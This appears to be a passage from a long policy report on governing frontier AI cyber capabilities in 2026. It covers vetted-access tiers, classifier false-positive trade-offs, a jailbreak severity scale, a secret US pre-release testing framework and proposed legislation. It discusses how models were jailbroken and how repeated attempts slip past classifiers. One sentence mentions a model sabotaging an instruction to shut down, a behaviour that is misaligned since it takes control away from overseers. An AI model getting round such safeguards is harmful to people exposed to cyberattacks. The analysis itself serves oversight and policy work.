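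OpenAI offered access more widely than Anthropic. It started a scheme in February, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and in April it added tiers that gave more powerful tools to users who passed stricter identity checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that the highest tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic chose organisations by how much depended on their software, while OpenAI mainly checked whether applicants could prove who they were and that they worked in cyber defence.

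The two schemes have since become more alike. Anthropic reorganised its *Cyber Verification Program* in October 2026, and OpenAI replaced its scheme's earlier names with Daybreak. Under both, a user applies for a tier and gets a model that refuses fewer requests.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws |
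| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | Sorting reported flaws, analysing malware, checking repairs |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Advanced authorised tests, controlled research on flaws |

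Anthropic requires more proof for the higher tiers. A security-testing firm that wants Red Team Access can show that it recently received public credit for discovering a flaw, or that it holds a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without either can offer a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of a recent job. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions.

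Approval does not remove every limit. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and election interference in all three tiers, and it normally stores users' data to look for misuse. OpenAI lets approved users test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. It keeps the standard safeguards on its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, for Blue users and loosens them only for Red users, who need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. Even highly skilled independent researchers normally can't get access to either company's least restricted models.

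The companies make most of these decisions themselves. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could improve security in general, and it says that buying its products doesn't guarantee access. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access together with the US government. According to an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and Glasswing's existing members move into the top tier without a new review. Anthropic can withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Applicants it rejects can reapply after seven days, but neither company's rules mention an appeal to anyone outside the company.

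Still, applicants can read these rules in advance, which nobody could do with the government's lists of approved users for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in June. Publishing the rules makes vetting more predictable but doesn't make it reliable. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people can fake credentials, that legitimate organisations contain insiders who may misuse access, and that small organisations may lack the staff to pass a demanding review. Many of these small organisations are the ones that most need help. Anthropic has tried to avoid the problem by limiting what a product does. According to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, business customers can now run Mythos 5 in a tool that scans their code for flaws and suggests repairs, and the company has set aside $35 million in credits for groups securing open-source software.

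### What Fable 5 blocks for everyone else

Most people never apply for special access, so the classifiers on the public model affect far more users than any partner list. Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to sort cyber requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited use** helps attackers much more than defenders. It includes ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, and ways to hide from security software. The classifiers are supposed to block all of it.
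- **High-risk dual use** is everyday work for professional testers and for criminals, such as breaking into a network or writing an exploit. Anthropic blocks this too, until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.
- **Low-risk dual use** tends to favour defence. Examples are scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large share.
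- **Benign use** includes debugging, installing fixes, and taking malware apart to see how it works. Anthropic does not intend to block it, but some blocks happen anyway.

Anthropic treats the search for a flaw as low risk if other widely available models could find it, and as high risk if only Fable 5 could. This distinction is difficult for a classifier to apply because it depends on what other companies sell and changes whenever one of them releases a better model.

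The safety margin covers much of the low-risk category and some benign work, so a request must look clearly safe to get through. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and the older Claude Opus 4.8 handles it instead. After a false alarm, the user therefore often gets a weaker answer rather than none.

An example with invented figures shows why so many of the blocked users are innocent. Suppose a million people each send one request, and 0.1% of the requests are harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful requests and 999,000 legitimate ones. The developer can choose between two settings for its classifier:

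| Invented figures | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests caught | 99% | 99.9% |
| Share of legitimate requests blocked | 2% | 5% |
| Harmful requests that get through | 10 | 1 |
| Legitimate users blocked | 19,980 | 49,950 |

With the narrow margin, the classifier blocks 20,970 requests, about 95% of them from legitimate users. This happens even though the classifier is right at least 98% of the time with both groups, because legitimate users outnumber the others by 999 to 1. The wide margin stops nine more harmful requests and blocks 29,970 more legitimate users, or 3,330 for each extra harmful request.

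Whether stopping the nine requests justifies annoying 3,330 programmers depends on what the requests would have produced. It probably doesn't if they would have produced clumsy phishing emails, but it does if one of them would have produced a working exploit for a hospital network. The developer has the best data on how often its classifier errs, but this is a judgement about how much harm and inconvenience other people should put up with.

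Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the narrow setting, someone who sent 100 versions of a request would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. So developers also watch for suspicious patterns across a user's requests, since 100 similar attempts are much easier to spot than one.

Before launch, Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If attackers are about as rare as in the example, almost all of those sessions would belong to people doing nothing wrong. The classifier that Anthropic added to get the export controls lifted flagged even more routine coding. So a developer doesn't always choose the setting its customers would prefer, although in that case the government had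 already taken the product off the market. Anthropic later adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier to block many fewer harmless requests. That may well have been the right decision, and Anthropic could make it as soon as it had the evidence.

The launch itself is harder to defend. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that as far as it knew, nobody else had either. A week later it released Fable 5, believing its new guardrails made the model safe enough, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. The two positions are compatible if the wide margin made up for classifiers that could not yet tell attack from defence precisely. But Anthropic did not need any outsider to agree that it had met its own condition. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026),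 a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, called Fable 5 the "supposed safe version" and pointed out how quickly people had got past its restrictions.

### Scoring a jailbreak

In June, Anthropic and the government could not agree on whether a jailbreak was trivial or an emergency. Anthropic responded soon afterwards by publishing a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. The scale runs from 0 (none) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each step to be several times more serious than the one below.

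A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results:

- **Capability gain**, the distance beyond existing tools, gets the top score of 4 only for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up an expert, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth** is the number of targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one flaw scores 0.
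- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack. It concerns skill at using AI models, while capability gain concerns skill at hacking.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher is keeping secret, can score 0.

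*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that produces a database attack found in common tutorials rates a 0, and a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack rates a 4.

The total gives a minimum rating. Reviewers can raise it if the total is too low for the actual danger, for instance because the model revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, or because nobody can fix the jailbreak soon. They can't lower it, which stops a developer from working out an embarrassing score and then explaining it away. If capability gain is zero, the scoring ends there and the jailbreak gets a 0, however broad or public it is.

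Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a small piece of logging software that a huge number of other programs use. In one case, someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021, before the flaw is public, and the model finds it. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have done so at the time, so the capability gain is large and the jailbreak is severe. In the other, someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw. Every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the attacker gains nothing and the jailbreak scores zero, even though the model has done the same thing.

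This is a sensible way to think about a single jailbreak, since hiding what every scanner can find protects nobody. Its weakness is the choice of tools to compare with. A developer can't lower the final rating, but if it picks those tools itself, as Anthropic did in June, it can arrive at a capability gain of zero before any rating is given. Letting an outside body choose the tools would largely solve that.

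It would also not prevent scores from improving when the world becomes more dangerous. If a careless company releases a powerful model with no safeguards, jailbreaks of every other developer's models start to score lower, because attackers can now get the same help elsewhere.

The scale also doesn't specify who has to act on a score. Anthropic has promised to start countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid, and it is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. But the June dispute began over a jailbreak lower on the scale. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the government stepped in when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. A common scale could have clarified what the two sides disagreed about, but Anthropic would presumably still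 have given the jailbreak a low score and officials a high one.

### Promises that a company can rewrite

Competition gives developers a reason to weaken all these arrangements. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025 to say it might "adjust" its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. A company that keeps strict safeguards while its rival has none loses customers, and attackers use the rival's model instead. But if every developer loosens its safeguards to match its rivals, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

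Anthropic's promises have changed more visibly. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if the model's abilities were well short of the danger thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. On 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0 and dropped its commitments to pause on its own. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

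One reason Anthropic gave was that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" in practice than it expected. According to AI News, the original policy had also assumed that governments would recognise the risks as models improved and help manage them, because one company might not be able to build some safeguards alone, especially those against state-level cyber threats. Version 3.0 was a response to how those assumptions had turned out. It also provides for published risk reports and outside reviewers, although METR, which reviewed part of one report in October, agreed that the risk from misaligned models was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

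In April, Anthropic kept its strongest model from the public at some commercial cost, even though it had just given up its promise to pause. Developers can evidently be more careful than their written policies require. But others can't count on this, since the same management could have released the model without breaking any rule.

Anthropic has replied to this kind of criticism that it does not want developers to have the final say. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic wrote that rules for releases should be "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers". It argues that developers should build and adjust the safeguards while the law sets requirements they all have to meet. Meserole was more cautious on the industry's behalf. He declined to recommend specific policies to Congress but urged it to strengthen existing voluntary channels, because that would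 be faster than building new institutions.

The industry therefore agrees that developers should do most of the technical work but disagrees about how far the law should bind them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in equal rules, which would impose the same costs on its competitors. But equal rules would remove the main reason developers give for loosening their safeguards, which is that a rival might release a dangerous model without safeguards.

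## The case for testing by national security agencies before release

Some people want national security agencies to test the strongest models before release, mainly because developers lack some of the information needed to set good release rules. For example, a developer can count the flaws its model finds in an email server, but it can't learn which of them a foreign intelligence service is already using. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, introduced a voluntary version of this testing. The government has kept most of the details secret.

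### What an intelligence agency can add

In the earlier example, Model K produced exploits for five flaws in a popular email server. The server's maintainers didn't know about the flaws, but somebody else may have. Suppose the NSA has watched a foreign service use two of them to read diplomats' mail. Everyone who runs the server urgently needs a fix for those two, but releasing Model K would reveal only the other three to that service. The developer couldn't tell from its results that two of the flaws were already being exploited, so it would need the NSA to identify them.

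The agencies can also test a model against systems that outsiders never see. Military networks run partly on software that AI companies can't obtain, so tests on web browsers and public code are a poor guide to what a model could do there. An agency could test the model on an isolated copy of such a network and fix any vulnerabilities the model found. Company frameworks also tend to leave out well-funded professional attackers, whom the NSA studies as part of its work.

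Testing before release also gives early warning. If testers learn in the first week that Model K can break into the email server, CISA can alert hospitals and water companies before anyone can buy the model. The developer could tell the people who maintain the server, as Carlini told FreeBSD's maintainers, but the developer probably doesn't know which utilities run the software or whom to call there.

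Support for early access crosses party lines. According to Görgen's *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026), Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies not to have it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more guarded. It concludes that a review window may help agencies find weaknesses and routes to abuse sooner, but might be too short to identify the risks. It also warns that if agencies store sensitive details of many models in one place, attackers will target it.

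The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign systems, and it can expect to lose the use of any flaw it reports. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows, and attackers soon built it into NotPetya. If the NSA used Model K to find a dozen useful flaws, it would have a reason to keep a few secret. The order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs, but its section on testing models does not require testers to report what they find. Görgen argues that this kind of testing gives one country's intelligence services early access to a model and does not count as a safety review.

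### Model K goes through Section 3

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to produce a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. The agencies had to consult several White House offices and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body.

The benchmarking process measures a model's cyber abilities and sets the threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination and must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA, but none of them has a veto. The agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

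Model K's developer therefore can't look up the threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that companies may not know in advance whether their models exceed it, and that the public had no chance to comment on the criteria, as it usually would on a federal standard. But the framework is meant to let a developer ask whether a model is covered while it is still in development. Model K's developer decides to ask because the model has produced five working exploits, and the director rules that it is covered.

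The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The 30 days count back from the release to partners, not from public release as news reports often say. If the developer hands over Model K on 1 March, the agencies can have it to themselves until 31 March, when the partners get it. If the partners then need a month to repair their systems, the public has to wait until the end of April. A developer that had hoped to sell the model from 1 April loses a month, even though nobody has refused it permission. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage can last.

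Terms on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property are supposed to protect the developer's secrets during the 30 days. Ropes & Gray advises companies to study those terms closely before opting in.

The developer and the government choose the partners together. The developer might propose the email server's maintainers and its own ten largest customers. CISA might want to add a hospital group, and the NSA might object to a foreign telecoms company. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners and no way to settle disagreements. It does separately instruct CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate, so small organisations have some claim to be included.

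Suppose the testers tell the developer on 25 March that Model K's classifiers are too weak. Section 3 has no rule about which safeguards are enough, and its last clause, 3(c), rules out reading the section as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. As written, the section lets the developer release Model K anyway. The developer could also have declined to take part, which the Congressional Research Service lists as a possible gap in coverage.

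The order specifies who picks the covered models, who tests them and who helps choose the first users, but not which safeguards are enough or who can stop a release. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* still considers the benchmark an important step, because any mandatory system would need a government test to determine when a model has become dangerous. By that reasoning, the agencies are building the hardest part of a licensing system, even though the order disclaims licensing.

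### From an "FDA for AI" to a voluntary order

The disclaimer resulted from a dispute within the administration. In early May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, publicly compared the planned scheme to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new drugs before companies can sell them. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly played the comparison down. Görgen says Wiles, Treasury Secretary Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross formed a camp that saw Mythos as a security emergency. David Sacks and his venture capitalist allies mainly saw American models as a competitive asset. Sacks argued that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber abilities within six months, so the government should harden American systems and leave American companies alone.

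The draft that leaked to POLITICO was much milder than the FDA comparison suggested. Participation was voluntary, and a clause already ruled out mandatory licensing. The draft's most demanding provision gave the government access to covered models for 90 days before launch.

Trump was due to sign the order on Thursday 21 May, with executives from the leading developers invited to watch. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks each spoke to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to a Washington Post report that Görgen cites. Trump then called off the signing. He told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker" and that he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. A source familiar with the conversations told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Zuckerberg and Musk both run companies that develop AI models, and Görgen notes that Musk's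 company stood to gain if the order collapsed.

The order Trump signed twelve days later kept the voluntary scheme and the clause against licensing but cut the access period from 90 days to 30. Sacks had told a senior official he worried that even the milder draft's voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory. Three weeks after the cancelled ceremony, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5.

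### The civilian testers

The government already had a way to test models before release. On 5 May CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the centre since 2024 and renegotiated their agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. It also tests whether models can help with biological and chemical weapons, while the order's benchmark covers only cyber abilities.

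But CAISI was politically weak. It had no permanent basis in law, and its director, Collin Burns, had lost the job after four days because White House officials were reportedly uneasy about his past at Anthropic. In the spring, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were competing for control of model testing. Görgen thinks the choice of agency mattered more than the cancelled ceremony, because a civilian regulator publishes its rules and can be taken to court over them, while an intelligence agency answers mostly to congressional committees that meet in private.

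The security officials gained influence in June. Cairncross and others told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials had also made the centre take down its announcement of the May agreements. Some people in the administration were annoyed because they thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's power, which suggests that it preferred testers it already knew.

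CAISI still tested GPT-5.6 before its public launch. By July its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was public, and CAISI had rated it roughly level with an American model about six months older, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The halt on publication was either temporary or did not apply to Chinese models.

The older arrangement was not especially open either. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave NIST access to major models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI was allowed to publish, and often did, but outsiders could not require it to. Moving the work towards the NSA made publication much less likely, but it did not take away any right the public had held.

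### The August framework

The agencies finished the framework on time, a White House official confirmed on 3 August without giving details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen it by the morning of 4 August, when officials were due to brief them (Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). At the briefing, officials told the companies that the government would not publish it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported worries that companies left out of the meeting would not volunteer for a scheme they knew so little about. Officials also said they were planning a public event to promote the framework.

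The contents are known only through people who were briefed. A covered model is reportedly one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art abilities and presents a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Fortune (2026) that nobody had clearly defined the last two terms. Companies should hand over a model that is close to ready for launch. The NSA's director sets the threshold, but officials from several agencies will run the review together.

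Testing a nearly finished model lets testers see the safeguards that customers will get. But the company then learns of any serious problem after it has set a launch date, when delay is expensive.

Limiting the framework to closed models leaves a large gap. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption on 5 August, although the Daily Signal reported the same day that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models. If open models ever match closed ones, the government will be reviewing only the models that are easiest to recall. Some smaller and open-source developers worry instead that customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

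Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) says it also wanted the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme. The first batch of records, 132 pages from the White House science office, was nearly all blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from it except that the head of that office and the government's chief technology officer were involved.

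In a second response, on 30 October, the government withheld everything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September. But it did have to provide an index of what it was holding back, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises. The index lists 30 records with 60 pages in total:

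- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, includes discussion of legal authority. The government cites this as the record that covers the legal basis for the framework.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI developers, dated 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model.

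The messages begin the day before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 and end two weeks after the release of Astra. The government was therefore clearing named customers before the framework existed and continued after it was finished. The index doesn't show which models or customers were involved, or whether the government turned anyone down.

### What could stay secret and what could not

Agencies have good reasons to keep the tests secret. If a developer knew the tasks in the benchmark, it could train a model to do badly on them or to refuse exactly those requests. Some of the best tasks may also be built on flaws that only the NSA knows about, and publishing the test would reveal those flaws. Publishing a list of trusted partners would show foreign spies where to look for a model with few safeguards.

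A column in Semafor argues that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on what is coming, which could help with both attack and defence, and that any government would want to keep such an advantage private. It also says there is probably little to hide, since nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. If that is right, the secrecy protects an intelligence advantage, and a completed review is not evidence that a model is safe.

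The government's formal grounds for withholding the records are broader. In its letter to Protect Democracy, it wrote that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security", and that the partner lists come from companies' confidential customer lists. It claimed it could not release any part of any record. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

It is hard to believe that every line of a seven-page framework is that dangerous. The order describes the benchmarking process, but not the framework, as classified. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which does not campaign for regulation, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

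De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, shows how the government could separate the two. She accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable. For decades, she points out, export rules have published technical limits, such as the length of an encryption key in bits, so that companies could work out their obligations while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. A frontier developer could likewise know which kinds of cyber ability trigger a review without seeing the test. She proposes five questions that a developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer. By November 2026, outsiders could answer very little:

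| De Mooy's question | What outsiders knew by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Reportedly closed, state of the art and a national security risk, with the last two undefined |
| How long can a review last, and what happens then? | Up to 30 days of government access, with no known rule on extensions |
| Who gets early access, and why? | The government clears partners, but the names and criteria are secret |
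| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | No known right of appeal |
| What will the public learn, and when? | No duty to publish results, or even to reveal that a review took place |

De Mooy wants developers to be free to release a model when the review deadline passes, unless the government names a legal power to restrict it and gives its reasons in writing. This would not reveal any test questions. She also wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

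The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses more on the risk of mistakes. The NSA's director sets the threshold and decides whether a model passes it, and no outsider has the access needed to catch an error. The federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do technical work for government agencies. Their staff already handle classified work and take no money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

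This proposal keeps the tests secret, which makes it easier for the government to accept. It would take some time, and a 30-day window doesn't leave much. The centres also depend on the Defense Department, the NSA's parent, for much of their work. They could probably be trusted to spot a badly designed test, but perhaps not to complain publicly if the NSA ignored them.

The secrecy also defeats one purpose of testing, which is to give people outside a company a second opinion they can trust. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that nobody can tell whether a model was approved or refused on its merits or because of political connections. Given the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, this is a practical problem for the security agencies too, because much of the country might not believe them even if they had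 excellent evidence against a model.

Congress may settle part of this dispute. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to the industry. From January, those chairs will be able to subpoena documents, and the framework is an obvious one to ask for.

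### Is the voluntary scheme licensing in practice?

Licensing means a company may not release a model without the government's permission. A voluntary scheme would amount to licensing if the government could withhold approval and developers could expect a penalty for releasing a model without it.

Adam Conner makes the fullest case that a de facto licensing system now exists, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step created it and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But he points to what happened after the order ruled out licensing. Anthropic was placed under export controls, and then GPT-5.6 had a limited preview and received what Axios called a "green light" for a broad launch. Conner argues that no developer who saw what happened to Anthropic can treat a government request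 as optional.

People who usually disagree with Conner's think tank reached the same view. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post on the Foundation for American Innovation's website, called the order an involuntary preapproval regime and said nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approved. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market group, told Semafor that the result looked more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden.

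The best evidence for their view comes from the government. Kessler's warning to Congress came close to announcing a penalty for developers that ignore the voluntary route. The 28 withheld messages also show officials clearing customers one developer at a time, which means they can refuse customers too. And Commerce can bring the restrictions back if Anthropic breaks the promises it made about future models.

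Just Security, however, argues that the President could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt. De Mooy agrees that the government has no general power to make developers hand over their models, short of invoking the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence. If a developer refused a review and Commerce retaliated with export controls, the developer would have a decent case, since it is doubtful that those controls cover access to a model on a server. But courts can step in only if someone sues, and the one known lawsuit over the June order ended without a ruling.

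The facts of June also fit licensing less neatly than Conner suggests. The government penalized Anthropic for not withdrawing a model that officials had already tested, not for skipping a review. One official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. This is closer to a product recall. American car makers certify their own cars and don't need a license for each new model, but the government can order a recall if a car turns out to be dangerous. The difference is that in vehicle safety and similar fields, as Tech Policy Press notes, the government relies on some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts can review.

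GPT-5.6 is a better example for Conner's argument. During the two-week limited preview, OpenAI needed the government's permission in practice, though not formally, and it wrote at the time that such a process should not become the "long-term default" (RANE, 2026).

Since August, the evidence has been thinner. OpenAI submitted Astra for review, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The company then released Astra even though its own tests had put the model in the highest danger category. There is no public case of a developer suffering for declining a review, or of a model failing one. But neither the companies nor the government have to disclose such cases, so the lack of public ones proves little. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which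 models the framework covers and who has been allowed to read it.

On this evidence, the government runs something close to a licensing system for early access, in which it approves customers by name. For general release, it has shown that it can delay one model and recall another, but not that it would punish a developer merely for releasing a model without approval. If a developer releases a covered model over the agencies' objections and Commerce responds with another letter, that would show that the voluntary scheme is mandatory in practice.

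Few companies will want to challenge the threat, and until one does, it may work as well as a law. That could be worse for developers than an explicit licensing system, where they could read the conditions in advance and appeal if the government refused them a license.

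## The case for a law with published rules and a power to block releases

Supporters of legislation want Congress to specify in law which models need special treatment, what testing they need and when the government may block a release. Their main concern is that a company's mistake could harm others. When OpenAI judged its protections good enough to release a model it had rated Critical, the company stood to earn the revenue, while hospitals, water companies and everyone who depends on them shared the risk. A hospital can't avoid that risk by declining to buy the model, because the risk comes from attackers who use it. Legislatures long ago stopped letting the makers of aircraft and medicines decide for themselves whether their products were safe enough to sell.

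The same people are wary of a government that acts without a clear statute. In June the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act. That law exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which people normally use to challenge arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. Anthropic could have argued in court that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but probably not that the decision was arbitrary. The voluntary framework that followed is secret, and a future president could tighten or abolish it without anyone else's approval.

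A statute could settle who decides, on what evidence and for how long. It would bind both a president who cared too little about the danger and one who overreacted to it. The idea has support from people who agree on little else. Anthropic wants a statute, and so does Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders. Lau and colleagues report that the group's roadmap calls for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

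### Five proposals since June

Two days after President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept an override, and Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos had persuaded her to support the bill.

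Seven weeks later the two sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as the core of the June draft without the sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. On the same day Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Both bills are still in committee.

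The two leading developers have published their own proposals. OpenAI released a blueprint in June, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is a critical commentary on it. Anthropic published a framework the same month and later turned it into a draft bill. It showed the bill privately to members of Congress before POLITICO published it on 16 October. The law firm Baker Botts summarises both documents in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

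| Proposal | Coverage | Tests | Who can stop a model, and on what grounds | Court review | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Frontier developers | Independent audits | See the FRONTIER Act, which replaced it | See the FRONTIER Act | Three-year override of laws on AI development |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties for the biggest spenders | Yearly audit; for the largest developers, outside assessments at least every six months | Commerce Secretary, for an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Federal district court in Washington, after a final order | Overrides state duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports; a November revision would keep stricter ones |
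| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop and earn at least $500 million a year | None before release | Homeland Security Secretary, after an incident outside testing | Federal appeals court in Washington | Overrides only public-records laws |
| OpenAI's blueprint (June) | Frontier models | Compulsory CAISI evaluation before release | CAISI cannot block a release | No CAISI block to review | Would depend on the bill that adopted it |
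| Anthropic's draft (October) | In its June framework, very large models from developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Regular reviews by registered evaluators | A federal judge, at Commerce's request, on similar grounds to the FRONTIER Act | The judge decides before any suspension | Overrides rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |

The AI Kill Switch Act is the narrowest bill. It requires companies to be able to shut their systems down, and it lets the government order a shutdown after something has gone wrong, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or a model's unintended conduct killing at least ten people or costing at least $100 million. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale in April, this bill would not have let anyone stop the sale.

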